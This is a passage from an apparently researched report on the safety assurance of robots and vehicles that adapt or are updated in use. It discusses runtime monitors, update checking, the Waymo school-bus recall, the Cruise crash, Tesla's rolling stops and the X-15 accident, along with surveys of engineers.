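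UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators for a similar purpose. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a specific claim in the assurance case. A measurement that crosses the threshold contradicts the claim, whether or not there has been an accident. The number of trays delivered per day is an ordinary performance figure because it doesn't bear on any safety claim.

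Suppose the maker claims the robot detects at least 999 of every 1,000 people in its path. The robot can't count the people it failed to detect, so somebody has to review recordings or compare them with a second sensor's data. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support the claim with 95% confidence.

| Method | Example for the care-home robot | What a bad reading means |
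|---|---|---|
| RELAX | Remind residents as close as possible to every two hours | The robot is meeting the requirement only partly |
| Awareness requirement | Deliver 98% of meals without help each week | The robot is missing another requirement too often |
| Leading indicator | Count sudden stops for people stepping out | An assumption behind the safety analysis may no longer hold |
| Safety performance indicator | Fewer than one missed person per 1,000 | A claim in the assurance case is false or in doubt |

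### Assurance cases that update themselves

A dynamic assurance case leaves gaps for evidence that nobody can gather before deployment, and software fills them while the system runs. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) give a detailed example, ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with three sensors. A controller monitors each sensor's measurement rate and, when a rate changes, can switch sensors on or off and adjust the vehicle's speed.

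| Requirement for the vehicle | When the software checks it |
|---|---|
| Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres | After each change |
| Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors per 10 metres | After each change |
| Among settings that satisfy both, choose the one with the lowest combined cost in energy and time | After each change |
| Stop if the controller finds no suitable setting within two seconds | Before deployment |

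Before deployment, engineers use a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a model, to verify that the controller can't get stuck and always stops the vehicle when it should. Each general check on the controller took less than 12 minutes. The engineers also test the software that runs the controller. They can't check the other requirements yet because these depend on how the sensors perform at sea.

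In one test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second and using its second and third sensors when the third slowed from four measurements per second to one. The controller considered 147 settings, made up of seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds. It calculated the expected measurements and energy use for each, discarded those that broke a requirement, and chose the most economical of the rest. The vehicle switched to its first and second sensors and sped up to 3.2 metres per second. The software then added the new calculations to the assurance case and stored the result, so an auditor could later see why the vehicle had changed its settings.

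The whole calculation took less than 1.5 seconds. A vehicle that kept its original settings would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 metres after this failure, and seven when two sensors degraded together. Calinescu and colleagues also ran 120 experiments with random energy costs and priorities, on vehicles with three to six sensors. The controller found a suitable setting whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

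The calculation takes much longer as the number of options grows. Six sensors and 21 speeds give 1,323 settings, nine times as many as with three sensors, so the check could take longer than the two-second limit and leave the vehicle waiting. The method currently suits systems with up to a few hundred settings.

ENTRUST works because engineers know in advance everything the vehicle can change and have a model that predicts how each setting will perform. For a retrained robot, they have no such list of changes and no such model. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements are correct and that the vehicle works as designed. If 20 measurements per 10 metres were too few to detect pollution, the assurance case would still count as valid after every change.

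### A fixed safety layer around a learning system

The main alternative is to leave the learning component unverified and surround it with a small safety layer that never changes. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual design, known as a Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

- a learning controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
- a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a limit is about to be broken
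- a simple safe controller, which engineers have verified
- a switch, which hands control to the safe controller when the monitor raises an alarm

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent harm. For the care-home robot, this means switching early enough to stop 50 centimetres short of a person. Let v be the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate and w the speed of a person walking towards it. The distance at which the monitor must switch is

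v × t + v²/(2a) + w × (t + v/a) + 0.5

The first two terms are the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the third is how far the person walks in that time. With invented figures of 1 metre per second for the robot, 0.2 seconds to react, braking at 1 metre per second squared and a person walking at 2 metres per second, the result is 3.6 metres. At half the speed, the robot can wait until the person is 2.1 metres away. If the person is standing still, the robot needs only 1.2 metres at its original speed.

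This calculation doesn't depend on the learned model, so it remains valid through every monthly retraining. But the safety layer also needs the person's position. A laser scanner can measure the distance to any obstacle without recognising it. If the layer instead relies on a learned person detector that the maker retrains every month, part of the safety layer changes with each retraining.

A fixed layer can protect a requirement if it can measure the relevant quantity reliably, compare it with a stable limit, and fall back on an action that is safe whenever the limit is close. Some of the care-home robot's requirements meet these conditions much better than others.

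| Requirement | What the layer can do | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Measure wheel rotation and cut power above a limit | A speed that is safe in an empty corridor may frighten someone with a walking frame |
| Force | Measure pressure on the arm and stop it pushing | Letting go may be dangerous if a resident is leaning on the arm |
| Zone | Compare the robot's position with a map and stop at the boundary | The map may be out of date |
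| Assent | Keep the robot out of a bedroom until somebody presses a button | Whether the resident understood and meant yes |
| Courtesy | Very little, beyond fixed rules such as quiet hours | Whether the robot should wake someone for lunch |
| Changed law | Keep enforcing the old limit | The new rule, until engineers change and verify the layer |

Assent and courtesy depend on what people mean, which no simple sensor can measure. The enforcement program that De Sanctis and colleagues built for SLEEC rules has the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" when it is too uncertain. That would help if the robot then asked a nurse, but not when the software was confident and wrong.

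Changes in the law are difficult for a different reason. If a regulator lowers the speed limit, engineers may need to edit only one number and repeat the verification. But if a new law gives residents the right to refuse to be recorded, a layer built around speed and distance cannot enforce it. A fixed layer protects existing requirements well, but someone still has to decide when those requirements need to change.

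### NASA's flight tests

In the 2000s, NASA tested learning control on a modified F-15 fighter jet. A neural network adjusted the control commands during flight so that the pilot could keep control after damage or a failure. The pilot could switch off the experimental system and return to conventional control. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a failure by locking one of the horizontal tail surfaces in place, and pilots flew in formation with and without the network.

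John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported mixed results in 2007. The adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response when the pilot raised or lowered the nose. But the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation when rolling, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The network was adapting to the aircraft while the pilot was adapting to both. A care-home robot could have a similar problem if it adjusted its path to residents who were also learning to move around it.

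### Learning that has to keep pace with change

The US Navy would like software that tracks movements on the decks of aircraft carriers and keeps learning at sea. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues tested a safety framework for such software at a Navy research centre in Lakehurst. They used small pictures of handwritten digits, rotated to imitate changing conditions, and did not use a robot or ship.

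One network, trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, classified digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 22% on those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The framework is meant to detect such a change and retrain the network. It keeps one set of network weights in reserve and trains another. The new set may replace the old one only if it meets the safety and performance standards. A human supervisor must also approve the replacement, unless the operator has turned that requirement off.

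Retraining made no significant difference in trials with quickly changing data, but with slowly changing data it kept accuracy higher and let the system work well outside its original range. Goodman and colleagues repeated each set of trials only three times, and the difference in speed is unclear, since the rotation increased by 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and by 5 to 20 degrees in the slow ones. Retraining plausibly fails when conditions change faster than the system can learn, but these trials don't establish the speed at which that happens.

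The framework also can't measure the networks' accuracy during operation, because new images arrive without correct labels. It uses the networks' confidence instead. In the experiments, confidence and accuracy tended to fall together, but the framework would not detect a model that was wrong with high confidence. It might even train the model on its mistakes as if they were correct, since it adds confidently labelled images to the training data.

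### Checking updates and undoing them

An update can make a robot worse without breaking any limit in a fixed safety layer. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and leaves out an optional alignment check. The force is still below the permitted maximum, so software that examines one action at a time would allow every grasp. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the robot's recovery procedure relied on the missing check.

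Their study, from April 2026, treats each new version as a candidate that has to pass four compatibility checks:

- **Interface:** the robot's other software can still use the module.
- **Policy:** existing restrictions still cover everything the module may do.
- **Behaviour:** the module doesn't cause more anomalies, retries or similar problems.
- **Recovery:** the robot can still stop safely and return to the old version.

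The candidate then runs in a sandbox, a test environment where it can't affect real work. Next, in shadow deployment, it receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the robot. If it passes, the system activates it, keeps monitoring it and can roll back to the old version.

The researchers tested this process on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. They prepared 18 good updates and 24 with deliberate faults. The initial checks accepted all the good ones and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. They then compared three ways of handling updates, in 15 runs with six rounds of updates each:

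| Result in the final round | Never update | Install every update | Check updates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated updates that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit is large, although the paper gives 40% instead of 60% for unchecked updates in another comparison. Qin and colleagues also write that checking preserves most of the benefit of upgrading, but their averages don't support this. Installing every upgrade raised the completion rate by 7.4 percentage points, while checking first raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The results varied so much between runs that the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

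Checking may also reject many good updates. In a further test under three sets of operating rules, the process caught every faulty version. The paper reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64% for the same test, but explains it by saying that stricter rules reject more candidates, including good ones. If the figure measures wrongly rejected updates, the process rejected more than half of the good ones.

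The researchers planted faults that matched the four checks, which probably made them easier to find than the unexpected faults that retraining can cause. Even so, the initial checks missed six of them. One type of fault raised the anomaly rate by four percentage points, just below the five-point threshold. Later stages caught it, but without them, five such updates in a row could have raised the rate by 20 points. This is another example of bio-creep, because the behaviour check compares each candidate with the version it would replace.

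Shadow deployment accounted for 40% of the problems found before activation, including unstable retries that the sandbox never revealed. It is limited for robots, however, because the old version moves the arm and the candidate's movements are never carried out. If the candidate would have picked up a cup from the other side, the test can't show what it would have done next.

Rollback worked in about 80% of attempts after the researchers disturbed the arm with sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions. That failure rate is high for a safeguard meant to be the last one, so a robot needs another safe option, such as stopping and calling a member of staff, for when it can't restore the old version.

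### EmbodiedGovBench

A benchmark could make such safeguards easier to compare across robots. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in 125 scenarios in a household simulator. The scenarios covered forbidden actions, worsening conditions, recovery from faults, updates during a task and human orders to stop or change course. About a fifth had no perfect solution, for example because two rules contradicted each other.

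| System | Governance score (maximum 1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with added rule checks, update checks and logging | 0.944 | 69.6% |
| Planner that chooses actions it judges feasible | 0.723 | 89.6% |
| Planner that writes its own control code | 0.636 | 88.0% |
| Planner that pursues only task success | 0.577 | 89.6% |

Three systems completed almost the same share of tasks but differed widely in how well they complied with restrictions. The planner designed only for task success detected 40% of the updates and violated the new permissions in half of the update scenarios. The planner with added checks detected every update and violated no permissions, but it scored only 0.32 for adapting its plans afterwards. In the human-override scenarios, it detected and followed every order and completed 52% of its tasks.

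The planner with checks scored high partly because of how the study was designed. The researchers gave it a separate component for most of the abilities that the benchmark measures, and they wrote the rules that determined the correct answers. Two of its competitors were simplified imitations of published systems. The recovery score was uninformative because all four systems got almost full marks while completing fewer than half the tasks in those scenarios. Qin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real deployments.

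The five people who wrote the benchmark also wrote the upgrade study, with one more colleague, and both papers belong to the same seven-paper research programme. The benchmark therefore isn't independent confirmation that checking updates works. Neither study used a physical robot.

### From simulation to physical robots

Simulation lets researchers plant a known fault and repeat a test hundreds of times without hurting anyone, but it also makes some of the hardest steps too easy. In the upgrade study, the simulator could restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm has to move to a safe position first. If the care-home robot is handing a resident hot tea when the monitor triggers a rollback, it has to finish or abandon the handover before changing software. The old version may also not be able to use habits that residents have taught the robot since the update, such as putting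 tea on the windowsill.

Delays, worn motors and slippery floors can make a version behave differently on a real machine than it did in testing. The upgrade study covered a single arm, so it didn't examine how to release an update gradually across a fleet or isolate a bad version after some homes had installed it. It also left out the people around the robot. Staff who have to restart it ten times a day may look for a way to disable the monitor, and residents may trust it more after months without an incident.

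The absence of unsafe updates in the simulated runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because fifteen runs of six rounds tested the checking process on at most 90 updates. By the 3/n rule, finding no unsafe updates among 90 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, a robot with monthly releases would have a one in three chance of receiving at least one unsafe update in a year, even if its updates were no harder to judge than the simulated ones. The researchers suggest starting on real hardware with one ability and two or three new versions. Such a test could show whether the stages work on a physical robot, but would be far too small to estimate how often they fail.

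## Recalls and accidents involving systems that changed or adapted in use

On public roads, somebody has to notice that a vehicle is behaving differently and then find out why, whereas researchers who plant a faulty update in a simulator already know which update it is. Recall reports, investigators' files and company documents show how people detected and explained such changes in a few cases. Manufacturers wrote many of these documents themselves, and investigators picked the cases because something had gone wrong, so the documents are better evidence of how a failure unfolded than of how often failures occur.

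### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

When a school bus stops with its signals on, Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in Austin during the 2025–26 school year.

The main account of the cause is Waymo's own, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. A tester who checked only whether the predictions had improved could easily have missed this effect on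 the existing feature.

The first dates below come from the recall report and from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file with which NHTSA opened the federal investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows for a school bus and then drives on, the first case Waymo later traces to the release; on the same day, a Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
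| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report about Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts 19 violations and demands a pause at bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus, after a remote worker's mistake |
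| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide on a fix, and another 18 to install it everywhere. Installation was fairly quick because Waymo owns the cars and could update them without a garage visit. It patched the new release instead of going back to the previous one. When Waymo filed the recall, every affected car had already had the fix for more than three weeks.

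Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case, and its engineers looked for a cause after the number of cases rose. But outsiders produced most of the public evidence. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and district police decide whether to mail the vehicle's owner a ticket.

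### Whether the update worked

The Austin school district complained in its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (20 November 2025) that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. This is weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo only began installing the updates on 5 November and finished on 17 November, and all 19 violations took place by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The dates do suggest that Waymo's assurance was premature.

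Violations continued after every car had the update, though apparently less often. The district had counted 19 in the first twelve and a half weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March 2026. That is six more in roughly 13 school weeks, or about 0.5 a week. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer of the 25 falling in the second period would be below 1%. The update, or something else that changed at about the same time, probably reduced violations in Austin.

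One reason it didn't end them may be that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the fault in the August release. Austin alone had documented 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't traced. The safety engineer Philip Koopman also doubts the company's explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't fit a fault that makes a waiting car set off too early. He suspects a larger change to Waymo's use of machine learning, but says this is speculation.

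The January violation had a human cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An update that only stopped the software from moving off by itself would not have prevented this, because meeting the requirement also depended on what a person in another state could see and how carefully they looked.

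In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for four hours of testing. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations still followed.

The latest federal figures seem at first to show that the fix failed. NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 covering 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. But the period after the fix was also much longer. There were about 13 weeks between the August release and the end of installation, and about 40 school weeks between then and the query. If NHTSA's count covers both periods fully and the fleet drove the same amount each week, a constant rate would put about three quarters of the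 incidents after the fix. "Most" could therefore mean that the rate fell or rose:

- If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate roughly halved.
- If 90% did, it nearly tripled.

The public can't tell which is closer to the truth, because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall query is only an inquiry, but it can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

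Waymo replies that it has received no school bus tickets since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and illegally passing a school bus rarely leads to a ticket if the bus has no camera. Georgia is one of only 25 states with laws on such cameras, according to the Georgia Department of Public Safety (2025).

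A much better measure, the failure rate per school bus encountered, was available. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the failure rate below one bus in 1,000. The fleet could have gathered that evidence within a few weeks if somebody had reviewed every encounter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how often each vehicle had met a stopped bus and which software version was running at each incident. Those answers would allow a comparison of failure rates before and after the update, but the recall report contains no such rates.

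Without them, comparisons with human drivers are also unreliable. Waymo said its cars perform better around school buses than people do. Koopman argues the opposite, because 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars is 12%, compared with roughly 1% for Austin's private cars. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, so it probably meets many more school buses than a private car does.

He also cites police figures showing that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second one. This comparison is more informative, though it has the same weakness. A person who gets a ticket usually drives differently afterward, but a ticketed Waymo car drives the same way until engineers change the software for the whole fleet.

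### Restricting use while a fix is unproven

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during bus hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Texas had barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so local officials could do little except issue tickets and complain. Koopman thinks Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the cars' operational design domain until it had a proven fix, for example by avoiding bus routes when buses were running.

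Waymo did restrict its cars in two later cases. In the first, according to NHTSA, it found that the cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and tightened its weather limits while it developed a permanent remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the second. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted motorway driving, made changes that improved the cars' response to closures, and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars entered construction lanes near San Francisco by driving between cones. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and resumed motorway driving on 25 June.

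This is close to what dynamic certification would require, because Waymo withdrew permission for one context and left the others in place. It also shows how a company can restore permission too soon. The first changes dealt with closures like those in Phoenix, but the next failures were of a different kind and happened in another city. In both cases the company itself decided when to narrow or widen the permission. It accepted restrictions on motorways and in bad weather but refused one that would have stopped its Austin service for about eight hours every school day.

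### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

The best-known robotaxi accident involved a Cruise car whose behaviour had not recently changed. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, held permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers. The DMV could suspend the permits if the cars were unsafe for the public or if the company misrepresented safety information.

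On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour.

Cruise's cars were programmed to pull over after a collision so that they wouldn't block traffic if damaged. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software didn't keep track of her. In Rushby's terms, the system stayed the same, but the assumption that the car would detect someone underneath it turned out to be false.

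Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown everything. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, without pointing out the dragging.

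The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. On 7 November, Cruise recalled 950 cars for an update that would keep them stationary after this kind of collision.

The suspension removed the danger at once but did not establish whether the software was now safe. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault before the collision and couldn't quickly confirm that the update had fixed it. Cruise never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

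### Tesla's rolling stops

In Tesla's case the unlawful behaviour was deliberate. In October 2020, the company sent a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to selected owners, who had to supervise the car. The software could drive through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. It did so only under certain conditions, such as detecting no pedestrians, cyclists or relevant moving cars nearby. The law requires a full stop, though many human drivers also roll through.

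NHTSA objected to the feature and discussed it with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla agreed to disable it, after 15 months of use. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

Tesla could disable rolling stops quickly because its engineers had written them as a separate function with its own conditions. A model trained on recordings of human driving might learn the same habit without having such a function. Engineers would then have to retrain the model or add a rule that overrides the habit, and check what else had changed.

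In February 2023, after removing the feature, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because the software might still let them enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely.

### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

The clearest fatal accident in which a system really did adapt during use is much older and involved the X-15, a US rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces worked well in dense air and hardly at all in thin air, so a fixed controller suited to one altitude would be too weak or too strong at another. The third X-15 therefore had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own strength in flight.

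The controller compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot had asked for and moved the control surfaces to correct the difference. In simplified form:

correction = gain × (requested motion − actual motion)

A higher gain gives a stronger correction. If the gain is too high, the aircraft overshoots, the controller corrects too strongly in the other direction, and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The MH-96 found a suitable gain by raising it until it detected a small oscillation, then lowering it slightly. It had no memory of earlier flights and changed only a few numbers, so it adapted in a much narrower sense than a robot that learns new habits.

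On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams was climbing to 266,000 feet in an X-15 when an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment interfered with the controller and flight instruments. The aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams apparently misread an instrument and steered further off course, and the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving.

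At that point the controller should have reduced its gain, because the air was rapidly getting denser and making the control surfaces more powerful. Between 118,000 feet and about 62,000 feet, where the aircraft broke up, the pressure of the oncoming air rose roughly ninefold, even though the aircraft was slowing down. But the nose had begun to oscillate up and down, the control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, and the gain stayed high. The oscillation left Adams too little control to pull out of the dive, and the forces tore the aircraft apart and killed him.

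Nobody on the ground could have corrected the controller in time. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so staff didn't see that the aircraft was pointing the wrong way. The investigators recommended adding a heading display and testing pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. NASA never tested a corrected controller in the same aircraft, because the only X-15 with an MH-96 had been destroyed.

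The controller was one of several causes. Without the electrical fault, the misread instrument or the spin, it might never have reached the conditions in which it failed. In 2010, the control engineers Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky simulated the flight and found that a modern adaptive controller could have kept the aircraft stable. So adaptation itself did not make the crash inevitable, although a simulation can't reproduce everything that happened on board.

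The same aircraft had completed 64 earlier flights. By the 3/n rule, that record was compatible with a loss rate of nearly one flight in 20. None of those flights included a recovery from a hypersonic spin, so engineers would have learned little about this failure even from a much longer record of normal flights.

### Injuries from robots that learn in use

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a robot injuring someone because of behavior it learned by itself while working. This could mean that such robots are safe, that there are very few of them, or that existing reports would not identify learned behavior as the cause of an injury.

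The lack of known injuries from robots that learn in use is weak evidence that such learning is safe. It is largely because few of these robots exist, and those that do mostly learn in laboratories or short trials, with trained staff nearby. Even 10,000 hours of learning in use without an injury would show only that injuries occur less than about once in 3,300 hours. One injury every 3,300 hours would be a poor safety record for a robot working all day in a care home.

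Reporting is also poorly suited to finding these cases. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Death records like these describe the event and the machine, but they seldom show whether the robot's behaviour had changed since installation. US employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries to the workplace safety regulator, but not every near miss.

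Compulsory reporting by manufacturers can produce far more records. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues found more than 10,000 reports about surgical robots in an FDA database for 2000 to 2013, including reports of 144 deaths and over 8,000 malfunctions. Surgeons controlled those robots directly, so the reports provide no evidence about learning, but they show that a reporting system can collect malfunctions as well as injuries.

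Suppose the care-home robot gradually learns to take corners more tightly, and a resident falls while stepping out of its way. Staff may record an ordinary fall, particularly if the robot never touched her. Unless someone compares the robot's route with the one it took a month earlier, the fall will not appear in any count of injuries caused by learning.

### Tracing an incident to a change

Regulators learn of crashes more reliably than of dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes, and *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026) shows that the agency opened an investigation five days later because of such a report. In the Atlanta school bus case, which involved no collision, NHTSA opened its investigation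 after 25 days, following a media report. But cars illegally pass school buses much more often than they hit children, so these violations can reveal a bad software release earlier.

Even a complete list of incidents may not show what caused them. Waymo's November update fixed the priority-vehicle fault but also made other changes to how the cars behaved around buses. If violations then fell, any of these changes, or extra training for remote assistants, could be the reason. When a maker retrains a robot every month, several thousand recordings may have contributed to a single change in behaviour, and nobody could identify which one caused it.

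Engineers can sometimes test a suspected change by replaying the sensor recording from an incident through both the old and the new software. If only the new version would have driven past the bus, the update probably caused the error. As with shadow deployment, the method works best for the first decision that differs, because the recording can't show what would have happened after a different decision. The maker must also have kept the old version and a log of which software, settings and human instructions were active during the incident. For a robot that learns on site, the maker would need regular snapshots of what each machine had learned, since two robots with the same version number might behave differently.

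## Surveys of engineers and experiments on whom people blame

Whether a maker can trace an incident to a change depends partly on what its engineers test and record. Surveys and interviews give some idea of this, but they show what engineers say they do, not how well it works. When the cause of an accident stays unclear, people still tend to blame someone. Psychologists study whom people blame by asking volunteers to judge short accounts of accidents.

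### How engineers come to trust software that adapts

In *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues surveyed 184 software practitioners in 21 countries, recruited through the researchers' own professional networks. Of these, 100 had worked with software that monitors itself and adjusts its own settings, most commonly cloud services that add or remove servers as demand changes. Robots were rarer, though one respondent described a machine that feeds mink and adjusts the portions according to how much food the animals left last time.

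The researchers asked these hundred people how they make sure they can trust such systems. Ninety-one gave usable answers, which mentioned 152 techniques:

| Technique | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Extensive testing | 58 |
| Monitoring and alerts during operation | 27 |
| Human supervision | 22 |
| Benchmarking | 10 |
| Careful design and development | 10 |
| Trust in another company's software | 8 |
| Continued testing during operation | 6 |
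| Limits on what the system may do | 5 |
| Verification | 3 |
| Rollback and similar measures | 3 |

The figures for testing and supervision are probably too high, because the question offered both as examples. The figure for verification may also overstate how often respondents meant mathematical proof, since one answer in that group refers to checks by staff in a cloud operations team. No category covers approval by an outside assessor.

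Engineers often keep the final decision about a change. Only 19 of the hundred respondents worked mainly with fully automated adaptation, while 31 worked with partly automated systems and 47 with a mixture. Some of these systems only recommend a change, which an engineer then approves or carries out. Respondents used self-adaptation less often to handle changes in business goals than to improve performance. In most cases, the software seems to adjust itself to meet a goal, and people decide when the goal should change.

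About half of the hundred people surveyed had faced risks at least sometimes when building these systems. One warned that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable on its own, can cause a worse failure than the original problem. The same problem can arise from a series of updates, where it is called bio-creep.

### What makes a changed model hard to assure

Engineers who work with learned models often have trouble saying what the model should be able to do. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most worked on vehicle perception or driver assistance, and two were academics with industry experience.

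One interviewee recalled a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Teams often found suitable data by trial and error, following habits that nobody had properly documented. If nobody has specified how many recordings in the care-home robot's training data should show walking frames or dim corridors, nobody can check whether next month's data are still good enough.

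Five interviewees also struggled to define what a runtime monitor should measure and where its limits should lie. A model may output a confidence score, but the interviewees didn't know how closely that score matched correct behaviour. Cars also have little spare computing power for monitoring.

A second check can also make detection worse. Suppose the care-home robot's detector recognises 99% of the people in its path, and a monitor confirms 98% of those correct detections. If the robot reacts only when both agree, it responds to about 97% of people. If it stops when either raises an alarm, it will miss fewer people but stop unnecessarily more often.

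Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One blamed this on a supplier that wouldn't reveal the details. A carmaker in that position can't easily tell whether an error after an update came from recognising an object, planning a route or carrying out the plan.

Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on machine learning. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, sets failure rates for hardware, but for software it concentrates on the development process. Standards published since the interviews may have filled part of this gap. The sample is too small to show how common these difficulties are, though the interviewees can explain how they arise.

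Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about explainable AI. Explainable AI methods try to show why a model produced a particular output, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it most. The experts found these methods useful for discovering errors during development. For certification, the experts largely expected the methods to provide at most one small piece of evidence, because the explanations can be unreliable and different methods can explain the same decision differently.

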